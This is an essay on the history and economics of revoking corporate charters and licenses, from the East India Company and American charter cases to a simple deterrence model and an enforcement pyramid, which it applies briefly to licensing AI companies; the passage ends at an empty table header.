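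Lord North, the prime minister, gained little by threatening the company under these conditions. As the charter neared expiry, he asked for a loan of £2 million in return for renewing it, then lowered the request to £1.4 million. When the directors refused, he threatened to end the charter. But Britain was at war with France, which wanted India's revenues for itself, and the company was paying for the British side's army in Asia. The parliamentary opposition also sided with the company. In 1781 North settled for a single payment of £400,000, which the company did not pay in full, and a share of any profits left after an 8 percent dividend.

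Charles James Fox went further in 1783 with a bill to put the company under much closer government control. Directors and shareholders allied with George III, the House of Lords rejected the bill, and Fox's government fell. His successor, William Pitt, offered terms the company could accept. Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control through which ministers supervised the company's political and military decisions, while the directors kept the trade and the right to appoint people to well-paid posts in India.

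In the short run, the arrangement was a retreat from Fox's plan. But it also meant that, for the first time, a government office in London read the dispatches from India and approved the replies. Over the next seventy years, that office gained much of the knowledge the state had lacked in 1773.

### Taking the monopoly apart

| Year | What the company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | A small part of its cargo space, 3,000 tons a year, which it had to reserve for British manufactures | The monopoly, for another twenty years |
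| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopoly of trade with China and in tea; the government of India |
| 1833 | The China and tea monopoly, and all its commercial business | The government of India until April 1854; a guaranteed dividend |
| 1853 | Its fixed term, its control of civil service appointments and some seats on its board | The government of India until Parliament decided otherwise; the dividend |
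| 1858 | The government of India and the army | The dividend |
| 1874 | Its existence | Nothing, but its shareholders received payment for their stock |

The reforms of 1773 and 1784 had both come in the middle of a charter term, in response to a crisis or a scandal. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) compare the chartered companies with SpaceX and argue that once a state depends on a dominant company, reform tends to come only after a disaster. That fits the rules on how the company governed, but not the monopoly, which Parliament dismantled in 1813 and 1833, both times because a charter term was ending.

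The company's opponents could organize around the renewal date. Liverpool merchants and Manchester cotton manufacturers had lobbied before the 1793 renewal and won only the 3,000 tons. Another war with France was coming, and Pitt could not risk offending the company, because 35 of its 69 members of Parliament supported his government. When renewal came up again twenty years later, the provincial towns sent 130 petitions to Parliament, and their industries had grown too large for ministers to ignore.

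The company was also unlucky. In April 1812, 57 percent of the company's members of Parliament sided with the government of Spencer Perceval. In May a gunman killed Perceval, and after an election that autumn only 28 percent sided with his successor, Lord Liverpool. Bogart gives this bad luck some weight. Investors can't have thought it decisive, because the company's shares lost only about 6 percent against those of the Bank of England between May 1812 and March 1813. Lord Buckinghamshire, who negotiated for the government, already favored open trade.

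Parliament opened the India trade but kept the China trade closed for twenty more years because the government relied more on revenue from Chinese tea. Duties on tea rose from 1.9 percent of government revenue in 1790 to 4.5 percent in 1810, while duties on the company's other goods, mostly from India, fell from 4 percent to 0.2 percent.

The old debt was no longer an obstacle either. It had reached £4.2 million in 1744, and the government redeemed it in 1793. Even if the state had still owed that sum in 1810, the debt would have equaled about 6 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 58 percent in 1750.

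### Buying out the shareholders

The British Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* ended the company's monopoly on trade with China and in tea on April 22, 1834. It also required the company to close its commercial affairs "with all convenient speed" and sell its warehouses, ships' stores and merchandise. The act's opening sections let the company keep governing India until April 30, 1854, but required it to hold its remaining property in trust for the Crown.

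The shareholders kept their dividend of 10.5 percent a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, which India's taxpayers had to provide. Over forty years this came to about £25 million. From April 1874 the state could buy out the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock. The directors had bargained hard over these terms and also obtained a reserve fund as security. In return, the company agreed to put its rights at Parliament's disposal.

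The guaranteed dividend made the later steps much easier, because shareholders whose income no longer depended on tea or conquest had little reason to spend money on elections to defend either. But it did nothing to discipline the company, because shareholders received the same amount whether the company governed India well or badly, and the people who funded the dividend had no vote in the matter.

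Parliament dropped the fixed term in the next renewal, the *Charter Act 1853*, which left India under the company only until Parliament decided otherwise. The act also cut the number of directors from 24 to 18 and let the Crown choose some of them, provided its choices had served ten years in India. It opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination, so the directors could no longer hand out those appointments, which had been their most valuable favors.

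Fixed terms had made the company vulnerable, but they had also protected it. From 1744 to 1853, it could count on keeping most of its position until a known date. It lost that assurance after 1853, so when much of northern India rose against its rule in 1857, Parliament did not have to wait for a term to run out or pay for breaking one. The Government of India Act transferred the company's powers to the Crown, and Queen Victoria's proclamation announced the change on November 1, 1858.

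Most officials kept their jobs but now worked for the Crown. Lord Canning, who had governed India for the company since 1856, stayed on as the queen's first viceroy, much as Sir Francis Wyatt had stayed on in Virginia in 1624. The Crown also took over the company's army.

The company survived for almost sixteen more years, with no territory, trade or troops, because the dividend arrangement of 1833 had not yet expired. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the payments on April 30, 1874, the earliest date the arrangement allowed. Shareholders could exchange their stock for government securities. The company dissolved on June 1.

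### What other chartered companies received

When James I took away the Virginia Company's charter, its shareholders got nothing. By the nineteenth century, British governments expected to pay compensation. Three later companies that had also governed large territories each gave up their powers for a lump sum and some continuing rights.

| Company | End of its powers | Money | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
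| Hudson's Bay Company (northern and western Canada) | 1870 | £300,000, from Canada | Its fur trade, the land around its posts, and a claim to one-twentieth of the fertile prairie |
| Royal Niger Company (Nigeria) | January 1, 1900 | £865,000, from Britain | Its trading business and half the mining royalties from part of the territory for 99 years |
| British South Africa Company (modern Zimbabwe and Zambia) | 1923–24 | £3.75 million, from Britain | Mineral rights and its interest in the railways |

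None of these payments depended on how the company had governed. The British South Africa Company seized land and cattle from the Ndebele and the Shona in the 1890s, yet it received the largest sum. It had paid its shareholders no dividends while it ruled, so the settlement rescued a poor investment.

The Hudson's Bay Company, the Royal Niger Company and the British South Africa Company were easier to remove than the East India Company, partly because the state wanted less from them. No British government relied on the Royal Niger Company, for example, for loans or a large part of its customs revenue. Each territory also had a successor ready to take over. Canada took the Hudson's Bay Company's land, the Colonial Office took the Royal Niger Company's, and the British South Africa Company's went to a settler government in the south and the Colonial Office in the north. Paying a company to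 leave secures its cooperation in the handover, which can be valuable when it controls the forts, records and staff.

### Did Parliament only lack the nerve?

In an essay that Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* traces to the New York Times, Dalrymple treats the company's fall as proof that states can master corporations. By his count, mastering the company took Parliament 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, along with a famine, a bankruptcy and a rebellion. He argues that governments today still have the tools to control the large American technology companies and lack only "the political nerve to use them".

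Part of the timeline supports him, because the government could have done far more than it did in both 1693 and 1773. William III restored the company's charters in 1693 when they were already void, and Parliament left its monopoly alone in 1773 when the company was begging for money.

But several politicians did have the courage to challenge the company, and they failed. Montagu gave the monopoly to a rival, but the old company forced its way back in. North threatened to end the charter, then had to settle for a fraction of what he had demanded. Fox lost his government. Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the company's former governor general, whose trial opened in February 1788 and ended seven years later with his acquittal by the Lords.

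The essay also overstates the effect of the legislation that followed the rebellion, because it wrongly says that the company's monopoly on Eastern trade lasted until the end of the company. Parliament had already ended that monopoly in 1813 and 1833, without a famine, a bankruptcy or a rebellion forcing it to act. The company's charter had had no expiry date since 1853, so it did not expire in 1874. The bribery inquiry that DT Next dates to 1693 took place in 1695.

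Dalrymple's earlier book, *The Anarchy*, was more cautious. According to History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study*, he concludes that states can regulate corporations, but that a corporation "will use all the resources in its power to resist". This fits the record better, because the company's resources changed so much over time. In 1698 it had forts and agents that its rival lacked, and in 1781 it had an army that Britain needed against France. By 1858 it had stopped trading, held its property in trust for the Crown and paid its shareholders a fixed income. Its officials could also carry on without it, so abolishing it took less courage than Fox had needed in 1783.

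## Why did charter revocation fade in the United States?

American states never gave up the power to revoke corporate charters. In the nineteenth century they used it against railroads, sugar refiners and distillers, and the courts mostly let them. Revocation faded because charters lost their value. In 1800 a company needed a special act of the legislature to get a charter, which sometimes included a monopoly. By 1900 almost anyone could get one by filing papers and paying a fee, so a company that lost its charter in New York could get another in New Jersey.

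### A charter becomes a contract

*What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?* (O'Kelley, 2021) counts Parliament's attacks on charters among the grievances that led Americans to revolt, above all a 1774 act that cut back self-government in Massachusetts. But the new state legislatures soon did much the same. *The Dartmouth College Decision as a Pillar of the Regulatory State* (Lamoreaux, 2019) recounts how Pennsylvania chartered the Bank of North America in 1782, repealed the charter in 1785 after the legislature's majority changed, and restored it on less generous terms in 1787.

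Dartmouth College was unusual only because its trustees took their case all the way to the Supreme Court. A royal charter of 1769 had put the college under twelve trustees who chose their own successors. In 1815 they removed the college's president, the founder's son, and he turned to politicians for help. New Hampshire's legislature responded in June 1816 by enlarging the board to 21, letting the governor and his council appoint the new trustees, and creating a board of 25 overseers who could veto the most important decisions. The old trustees refused to accept the changes. For a while two rival institutions operated, each with its own students and faculty, and the old trustees sued for the college's records and seal.

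The US Constitution forbids states to pass any law "impairing the obligation of contracts". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall considered it obvious that the college's charter was a contract. Donors had promised money for a college if the Crown would incorporate it, and they handed over their property in reliance on the charter the Crown then granted. New Hampshire's side objected that if every arrangement between a state and its citizens counted as a contract, legislatures could never reform their own institutions. Marshall agreed that states could reform their own institutions, and that New Hampshire could have changed the college as it liked if the college had been part of the government or had lived on public funds. But its money came from private gifts, so the state could not rewrite the charter without the trustees'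 consent.

Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature could change a charter later only if it had reserved that power in the grant itself. Massachusetts judges had said the same in 1806. A company that accepts a charter with such a reservation clause agrees in advance that the state may amend or repeal it, so a later repeal does not breach the contract.

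States responded by reserving the power to amend or repeal the charters they granted. New Jersey put a reservation clause in a bank charter in 1824, and in 1831 Massachusetts made every future charter subject to amendment or repeal "at the pleasure of the legislature". Most state constitutions eventually required such clauses. Lamoreaux points out that even older companies rarely kept their immunity for long, because many had charters with an end date or a limit on their capital. When they asked to extend the charter or raise the limit, the legislature could insist on a reservation clause in return.

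The US Supreme Court read these clauses broadly in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* In 1872 Massachusetts had repealed the five-year-old charter of the Marginal Freight Railroad Company, a Boston street railroad, and a shareholder sued. Justice Samuel Miller wrote for the Court that the legislature did not have to give a reason for the repeal and that judges could not ask whether it was fair. The company kept its horses, harness, stables and the debts owed to it, but it could no longer run cars through the streets.

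The act that ended the old company's rights also chartered a second company, the Union Freight Railroad, to run on the same streets. The new company had four months to take over the old tracks, and it had to pay for them. Massachusetts therefore had a substitute operator, which James I had lacked in 1614. The repeal also hurt because the old company needed Boston's streets, and no other state could let it use them.

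### Licensing a rival

Eighteen years after Dartmouth, the Supreme Court allowed states to destroy the value of a charter without altering the charter itself. In 1785 Massachusetts had chartered a company to build a bridge between Boston and Charlestown and collect tolls for forty years. The legislature extended the term to seventy years in 1792, partly because it had just authorized another bridge that might reduce the company's income. Then in 1828 it chartered the Warren Bridge, whose Boston end was about 800 feet from the old bridge's. The new bridge became free to cross within a few years, and travelers stopped paying to use the old one.

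In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the older bridge company argued that the state had implicitly promised in its charter not to license a competitor nearby. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Roger Taney read public grants strictly, so a company received only what the words of its charter gave it, and this charter did not mention exclusive rights. Taney also worried that if every old charter contained an implied monopoly, turnpike companies could demand that the courts shut down the railroads and canals that had already taken their business.

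An explicit promise not to allow competitors would still have bound the state. The Court later enforced a clause in a bridge charter that barred any other bridge within two miles. After 1837, though, a legislature that had made no such promise could discipline a company by allowing competition, without proving misconduct or interrupting service. Competition is a clumsy punishment because it hurts a well-run company as much as a bad one. It also takes years and requires someone willing to build a competing bridge.

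### The Bank War

The most famous American charter fight ended in non-renewal, though President Andrew Jackson moved against the Bank before its charter expired. Congress had chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for twenty years. The Bank had $35 million in capital and, at its height, 25 branches (Hill, *The Second Bank of the United States*). It held the federal government's money and made its payments. It also restrained state-chartered banks. When they issued too many notes, the Bank could collect those notes and demand payment in gold or silver.

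The Bank's supporters asked Congress to renew the charter in January 1832, four years early and in an election year. Congress agreed, but Jackson vetoed the bill. He distrusted all banks, and he also objected on constitutional grounds that the Bank gave great power to a few private citizens over whom Congress, the president and the voters had little control. His opponents could not find the two-thirds majority to override the veto, and he won re-election easily.

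Jackson could not revoke the Bank's charter, which still had more than three years to run, so he took away the Bank's largest customer, the government. Only the secretary of the Treasury could legally remove the federal deposits, and in March 1833 the House voted overwhelmingly that they were safe in the Bank. According to *Removal of Deposits*, Jackson moved one secretary to another department and dismissed the next, William Duane, for refusing to give the order. He then appointed Taney, the future chief justice, who gave it that September. The government deposited new revenue in selected state banks and spent down its balance of about $10 million at the Bank. The Senate censured Jackson for acting arbitrarily and unconstitutionally, as the University of Texas' *The Celebrated Bank War* notes, but the government did not return the deposits to the Bank.

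Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president, retaliated by restricting credit. The Bank's loans fell from about $64 million in August 1833 to about $55 million at the start of 1834. Some of this was unavoidable because the Bank was losing $10 million in deposits, but Biddle also hoped that borrowers' distress would force Jackson to return the deposits and perhaps renew the charter. In Hill's account, the tactic backfired because it seemed to confirm that the Bank served the rich and could hurt everyone else. In April 1834 the House voted against renewal.

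When the federal charter lapsed in March 1836, the Bank already had a new one from Pennsylvania. It kept its headquarters and its president, Nicholas Biddle, but gave up its public duties. Biddle turned it into a much riskier business that speculated in cotton and sold American state bonds in Europe. It stopped paying out gold and silver in 1839 and failed in 1841. Jackson had ended the Bank's national role and removed whatever restraint the federal connection had provided, but the Bank could stay in business because another government was willing to charter it.

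### Did ending the Bank cause the Panic of 1837?

In May 1837 banks across the country stopped exchanging their notes for coin. Historians long blamed Jackson, arguing that state banks, with no national bank to restrain them, had lent recklessly and fed a boom and then a crash. A boom did occur. Between 1832 and 1836 the US money stock rose from $150 million to $276 million, and wholesale prices rose by about half.

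The economist Peter Temin tested this story in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). He found that state banks held as much coin in reserve for each dollar of notes and deposits in 1836 as in 1832. If they had thrown off their restraints, that ratio should have fallen. The country had more coin, mostly Mexican silver, which American merchants used to ship to China to pay for goods. By the 1830s China was buying opium from British traders and needed British money, so the Americans paid with claims on British cotton buyers and the silver stayed in the United States. Temin blamed the panic on the Bank of England, which tightened credit in 1836 and helped push down the price of cotton.

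Later work put some of the blame for the crash back on the federal government. Sylla, in *Jackson and Biddle Exonerated?*, finds Temin convincing on the boom but less so on the crash. By 1836 the government had paid off its debt, and Congress ordered the Treasury to distribute the surplus among the states. Peter Rousseau traced the transfers that followed. From August 1836 to July 1837, the Treasury drew over $10 million out of New York City's banks, whose coin reserves had dropped from $5.9 million to $1.5 million by May 1837. Jackson had also begun to require payment in coin for federal land, which drew more coin toward the frontier.

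The lapse of the charter therefore probably did not cause the panic. The government's handling of its own deposits, which it had scattered among state banks after 1833, made the panic worse. The lasting effects are easier to identify. The public trusted banknotes less and held more coin, a habit that Stanley Engerman estimated cost the country 0.1 to 0.15 percent of its output in the 1840s and 1850s. Financial crises also became more frequent. When Jackson's veto let the federal charter lapse, the country lost the only institution that restrained the other banks, and Congress did not create a lasting replacement until the Federal Reserve, which opened in 1914.

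### Suing the trusts

Half a century later, state attorneys general tried revocation against the largest industrial companies in the country. In the 1880s competing firms had begun to combine through trusts. Each company's shareholders exchanged their shares for certificates from a single board of trustees, which then ran all the companies as one. Because each company remained legally separate, with its own state charter, prosecutors could bring quo warranto, the old English action, and argue that the company had forfeited its charter by joining the trust.

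New York sued the North River Sugar Refining Company, a member of the sugar trust. The company could plead that its shareholders, not the corporation, had joined the trust. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1889), Judge Barrett therefore had to decide whether the acts in question were the corporation's own and, if so, whether they were grounds for forfeiting its charter under the state code. He ruled for the state on both questions. On appeal the next year, Judge Finch called the penalty "corporate death" and wrote that it required grave cause and material misconduct. He found both because the company had given up control of its affairs to what amounted to a partnership of corporations, which the law did not allow.

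The state's complete victory changed very little. In January 1891 the refiners regrouped as the American Sugar Refining Company, a single corporation chartered in New Jersey. Because it owned the refineries directly, there was no longer a trust to attack.

Ohio's case against Standard Oil went less far than its reputation suggests, because the company kept its charter. Attorney General David Watson sued the company's Ohio branch after the trust agreement became public. Marcus Hanna, a businessman prominent in Watson's own party, and others pressed him to drop the suit, but he refused, as Ida Tarbell relates in The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*. In 1892 Judge Minshall ruled in *State v. Standard Oil Co* that the company had joined the trust without the power to do so. But the state had waited too long to demand the charter, so the court instead ordered the company out of the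 trust agreement. Ohio law provided for this milder remedy. The Ohio Supreme Court (1926) quoted a statute that let judges bar a corporation from an offending practice without dissolving it.

The trust then announced that it would dissolve, but Tarbell called the dissolution only "apparent". An 1892 assignment form, reproduced in PageTutor's *Forms of Mr. Rockefeller's Certificate of Holdings in the Standard Oil Trust*, shows that the trustees in charge of winding it up included John D. Rockefeller, Henry Flagler and John Archbold, who had been running it. In 1899 they settled on a more permanent arrangement, in which Standard Oil of New Jersey raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged the new shares for those of the other companies in the group. The combination held together until 1911, when the US Supreme Court broke it up under federal antitrust law.

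A trust that reorganized as a single corporation was still at risk if it stayed in a hostile state. The whisky combination had reorganized in Illinois, and in 1895 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a judgment against it in *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney*. New Jersey was the better choice because its legislature wanted the business.

### Why a new charter was always available

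Two changes made charter revocation an ineffective sanction, and legislatures had good reasons for the first. When each charter required its own act, politicians granted charters to friends and denied them to enemies. In the 1840s and 1850s, many states passed general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met standard conditions form a corporation. These laws removed much of the favoritism, but they also meant that a company that lost its charter could quickly get a new one.

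Competition among the states also discouraged revocation. In 1889 New Jersey allowed its corporations to own shares in other companies, which most states did not allow. Large firms reincorporated there without moving their factories, and their fees and taxes soon covered much of the state's budget. Revoking charters freely would have cut into that income. When New Jersey tightened its corporate laws in 1913 under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies turned to Delaware, which had copied the older, looser rules.

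In principle, other states did not have to accept this. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1869 that a state could exclude an out-of-state corporation or admit it on whatever terms the state chose. In *Harding v. American Glucose Co* (1899), the Illinois Supreme Court held that out-of-state corporations had no greater powers in Illinois than local ones, and that a court could stop one from transferring its Illinois real estate to a trust. Excluding a company from a market it needs is a much more serious threat than revoking its charter.

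Texas expelled Waters-Pierce, an oil distributor tied to Standard Oil, and the US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1900. The company reorganized under the same name, declared it had no link to any trust, and received a new Texas permit within months. Texas later learned that Standard Oil still owned most of the shares. It sued again, and by 1909 it had collected more than $1.6 million in penalties and expelled the company a second time. So exclusion could work, but it took a determined state more than a decade and protected only Texas.

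Minnesota had less success against Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company (a corporation that exists to own shares in others) that controlled two railroads competing in Minnesota. The state took its complaint directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in *Minnesota v. Northern Securities Co.* (1902) because other shareholders with a stake in the outcome were not parties. The federal government sued the same company under the Sherman Antitrust Act and won in 1904. Federal antitrust law applied regardless of who had issued a company's charter, so moving to New Jersey was no defense. As federal enforcement grew, state attorneys general had less reason to use quo warranto.

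### The petition against Unocal

State codes still contain the power to revoke charters, and activists rediscovered it in the 1990s. On September 10, 1998, about thirty groups and individuals, including the National Lawyers Guild and the Rainforest Action Network, asked California's attorney general to have a court dissolve the Union Oil Company of California (Unocal). Their 127-page petition relied on a "seldom-used section" of the state's corporate code, according to the Daily Journal's *Groups Want AG to Dissolve Unocal Over Alleged Abuses* (1998). Its ten counts covered environmental damage, the treatment of workers and complicity in human rights abuses abroad. The Progressive Populist reported that Robert Benson, the law professor who led the effort, asked why California limited people convicted of crimes to three strikes but set no limit for big corporations.

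According to *Revoke UNOCAL's Charter*, the petitioners wanted the court to appoint a receiver, an outside manager who would wind up the company's business while protecting jobs, customers and suppliers.

California Attorney General Dan Lungren, who was then running for governor, rejected the petition to revoke Unocal's charter within days, in a letter that gave no reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lungren Won't Revoke Union Oil Charter*. Unocal had denied breaking any law and called the petition political. The groups filed it again in April 1999 with Lungren's successor, Bill Lockyer, who also refused. According to CorpWatch's *CA Attorney General Refuses to Revoke Unocal's Charter*, Lockyer conceded to the petitioners that his office could ask a court to revoke a charter and might consider it in a proper case, but he did not think Unocal's was one.

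The petition failed mainly because the petitioners needed an elected official to act and could not force him to. Lungren and Lockyer would have had to take on a large California employer over conduct that was partly overseas, using a remedy that hardly anyone had used on a big company in living memory. Ordinary lawsuits were available and carried less risk. Burmese villagers sued Unocal for damages over abuses along a gas pipeline and obtained a settlement in 2005. Dissolution might not have achieved much more. The receiver would probably have sold the oil fields and pipelines to another company and passed the proceeds to the shareholders, who got a similar result when Chevron bought Unocal that year.

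An attorney general willing to seek dissolution still has to persuade a judge. Letitia James of New York sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, which the state had chartered in 1871, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves. In March 2022 the judge dismissed the request for dissolution but let the claims against the executives continue. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the association and its members, and that the court could address it with less drastic remedies.

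## When is a threat to revoke believable?

California law let the state ask a court to dissolve Unocal, but two attorneys general in a row declined to try. A power like this deters a company only if the company expects the state to use it. Economists call the threat credible if carrying it out would be in the state's interest when the time came. Even a company with a valuable license can safely ignore the threat if revocation would plainly do the state more harm than good.

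### What the firm and the state each weigh

Suppose a company is thinking of breaking a condition of its license, perhaps by skipping an expensive safety test. It complies if the loss it expects is larger than the gain:

p × q × V > G

If the state catches the company, it revokes the license only if the harm this prevents is larger than the cost:

H > (1 − s) × U + K

The values below are invented, with amounts in billions of dollars.

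| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the state detects the violation | 0.4 |
| q | Chance that the state revokes the license once it has detected the violation | To be worked out |
| V | Value of the license to the company | 100 |
| G | Company's gain from breaking the rule | 2 |
| H | Future harm that revocation would prevent | 10 |
| U | Users' loss if the service stopped and nobody replaced it | 5, later 40 |
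| s | Share of that loss that rivals could make good | 0, later 0.5 |
| K | Compensation the state would have to pay | 2 |

For the company, p × V is 40, so a q of 5 percent, or one revocation for every twenty detected violations, is enough to match a gain of 2.

While the company is small, the state can easily create that risk. If U is 5 and there are no rivals, the state loses 5 + 2 = 7 by revoking the license and prevents harm worth 10, so it revokes. The company foresees this, so it runs the test.

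A few years later, U has grown to 40, and rivals could replace half of the service. Revocation now costs 20 + 2 = 22 and still prevents only 10. The state backs down, q falls to zero, and the company can skip the test even though its license is still worth 100. Revocation would make sense again only if rivals could replace more than 80 percent of the service. A company can therefore protect itself from revocation by making itself hard to do without, as the East India Company did with its loans and its army.

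Suspension is a weaker penalty than revocation but easier to impose. If a suspension costs the company 20, the threat deters once the chance of suspension reaches 25 percent, because 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2. Suppose suspension causes a fifth of the disruption that revocation does, or 4, and requires no compensation. The state would then suspend the license whenever doing so prevented more than 4 of harm.

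The model leaves out some reasons to revoke. A state might accept a loss in one case to deter other license holders, though this makes more sense when it licenses hundreds of banks than when it licenses three or four AI developers. The company also can't be sure how officials will judge the harm. If it thinks there is even a one-in-twenty chance that they will estimate H at more than 22, the threat still deters it. For a violation that could lead to a catastrophe, H might be far higher.

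A regulator would need revocation less often if unsafe companies never applied. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) formally models a licensing scheme meant to deter them. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and the evidence about its AI model determines the highest price it may charge. If the regulator sets the terms correctly, a non-compliant company can't expect to earn back its fee, so it stays out. The scheme doesn't physically stop anyone from releasing a model, and it assumes that companies act rationally.

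### Smaller sanctions first

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that an agency whose only real power is to suspend or withdraw licenses often has little credibility. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that the public would accept it only for an extraordinary offense. Similarly, when rape carries the death penalty, jurors who find that excessive will not convict.

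They proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts gently and moves up a step each time the company fails to comply. Their example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six steps:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. Civil fines
4. Criminal prosecution
5. A plant shutdown or temporary suspension of the license
6. Permanent revocation

Most cases should end at the bottom of the pyramid. The middle steps let the regulator match the penalty to the offense. An agency with only one or two penalties has nothing suitable for minor violations, and may have nothing severe enough for the worst ones.

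The steps also discourage stalling. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a company can gain by holding out, because negotiating with an agency postpones the cost of complying and may reduce it. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections, that gain shrinks.

Ayres and Braithwaite, drawing on interviews with executives and visits to coal mines and nursing homes, argued that fear is only one reason companies comply. Many managers took expensive steps to comply even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, because it was the law or they thought it was right. These managers grew resentful and less cooperative when inspectors treated them as cheats. The regulator should therefore begin by cooperating, punish a company that exploits this, and forgive it once it complies. The formula p × q × V leaves these motives out, so it probably understates how often companies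 obey and overstates what a bigger threat would achieve.

Braithwaite (2018) later described deterrence as a weak strategy, best tried after other approaches have failed, and warned that threats sometimes provoke defiance. *Responsive regulation*, a page on John Braithwaite's website, lists several studies as evidence that the broader approach works, including a 2016 review of research on corporate crime. Braithwaite selected these studies himself, so the list is not neutral.

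Ayres and Braithwaite also expected that the more severe the penalty at the top of the pyramid, the less often a regulator would need tough measures. This holds only if companies think the regulator might use that penalty. In the example, revocation is no longer believable once U is 40, so suspension becomes the most severe believable penalty. Even if every detected violation led to suspension, the company would expect to lose only 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it would gain from any violation worth more than that.

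A government can make the threat believable again by making the penalty automatic. For whole industries, Ayres and Braithwaite described a second pyramid, which runs from self-regulation to fixed rules whose penalties officials cannot waive. They compared those penalties to an army burning the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows it can't retreat. But a government can usually reverse an automatic penalty, as William III did in 1693 when he restored the East India Company's charters after they had been automatically voided.

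### Competitive bidding and the Oakland cable system

A state could also make revocation easier by ensuring that another company always wants the license. The economist Harold Demsetz suggested a way to do this in 1968, though his main concern was prices. Laying water pipes or television cables for a whole town is cheapest when one company does it, and economists had assumed that this company would charge a monopoly price unless the state regulated it. Demsetz replied that many companies can compete to become that supplier. If the town gives the franchise to whichever company promises the lowest price, bidding should push the price down toward cost.

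The idea is older than Demsetz. In 1859 the reformer Edwin Chadwick wanted to put London's water supply up for competition, and thought a company might offer to supply each house for a little over twopence a week (quoted in Crocker and Masten, *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, 1996). In 1972 the legal scholar Richard Posner recommended auctions for cable television, with short franchises and a right for each new winner to buy the old operator's equipment at its original cost, less depreciation. An operator that served its town badly would then run a real risk of losing the next auction.

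The economist Oliver Williamson replied with a case study of Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids for a fifteen-year cable franchise, which would go to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. Focus Cable offered $1.70, about half the next-lowest bid of $3.48. Backing from an experienced Denver company had helped Focus qualify. That company had withdrawn by the time Focus made its offer, but Focus still won.

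Oakland's cable ordinance let the city end a franchise for non-compliance after thirty days' notice and a hearing, charge $750 for every day that construction ran late, and buy the system. Crocker and Masten recount that the city had disputes with its operator over price, quality and timing, but was unable or unwilling to take over the system and give it to someone else.

Williamson thought this would happen often, because companies bid on roughly equal terms in the first auction, but the winner then has cables in the ground and employees who know how the system works. To replace that company, officials would have to admit they made a mistake in choosing it, and the new operator would have to agree with the old one on what used, specialized equipment is worth. Williamson was more hopeful about services such as local flights, where a new operator can buy used planes.

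Later studies found that Oakland was worse than most. Robin Prager examined 92 Massachusetts communities and judged their experience of bidding "quite favorable". Mark Zupan found that cable operators seldom broke their promises, and that renewed franchises differed clearly from new ones on only two of the six terms he compared. He credited penalty clauses, the bargaining power of cities and the operators' concern for their reputations.

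Only 7 of 3,516 cable communities, about one in 500, failed to renew with their existing operator. Cities may have rarely replaced operators because the threat was enough, but in another of Prager's surveys, more than a fifth of communities reported problems such as major disputes, late construction or poor service. If that rate held across the country, only about one troubled community in a hundred replaced its operator. An operator could reasonably have expected its city to complain and then renew. Crocker and Masten point out that these studies don't compare bidding with ordinary regulation, so they can't settle which works better.

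In 2006 Oakland again gave in to a cable company. The city had passed an ordinance that would have required franchise holders such as Comcast to let their workers decide whether to unionize. According to *The cable that binds* (Phelan 2006), Comcast sued and moved to void a tentative franchise agreement, and the council repealed the ordinance.

### The promise that investors need

A license that the state can withdraw too easily deters investors, as North and Weingast argued about the Stuart kings. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller found something similar when they compared modern telephone companies in several countries. In Crocker and Masten's summary of that work, private companies kept investing only where rules limited what regulators could do, the government could not easily change those rules, and some institution enforced both limits.

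Investors therefore need a promise that the state will not revoke a license without cause. This promise also helps deter violations. In the example, a company that breaks the rules has a 2 percent chance of losing its license (0.4 × 5 percent). If officials also revoked licenses to punish political enemies, so that a company that obeyed every rule faced the same 2 percent risk, obeying would do nothing to protect its license.

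A law can support the promise by requiring compensation for a revoked license only if the company has not broken a stated condition, and by guaranteeing a hearing. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might have been at fault. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a court might require a similar hearing before an AI company loses its license. It says courts would probably let the government act before a hearing in an emergency, since they have allowed this for diseased food.

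### A checklist, applied to the past

The model and the promise to investors suggest five features that would make a threat to revoke both believable and fair:

- **Substitutes.** Another operator can take over most of the service, which raises s.
- **Smaller sanctions.** The state can fine or suspend the company, so it doesn't have to choose between revocation and nothing.
- **Clear grounds.** The company knows which acts would cost it the license, and that it is safe if it avoids them.
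- **Fixed review dates.** The license runs out unless the state renews it.
- **Independence from the firm's money.** The state doesn't rely on the company for loans, fees or taxes that it would lose by acting.

Cable television shows how the last two can go wrong. Under *47 USC 546*, a city may open a public review of its operator's record about three years before the franchise expires. But the Town of Carlisle's *Cable Franchise Renewal Fact Sheet* (2018) explains that Congress also designed the renewal process to protect the existing operator's rights. Money was another obstacle, because most cities originally gave one company a monopoly and, as *Video Killed the Franchise Star* (2006) recounts, could then share in its profits by shielding it from competitors.

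The table below applies the checklist to companies from earlier sections and to Oakland. The scores are judgments made with hindsight.

| Case | Substitutes | Smaller sanctions | Clear grounds | Review date | Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
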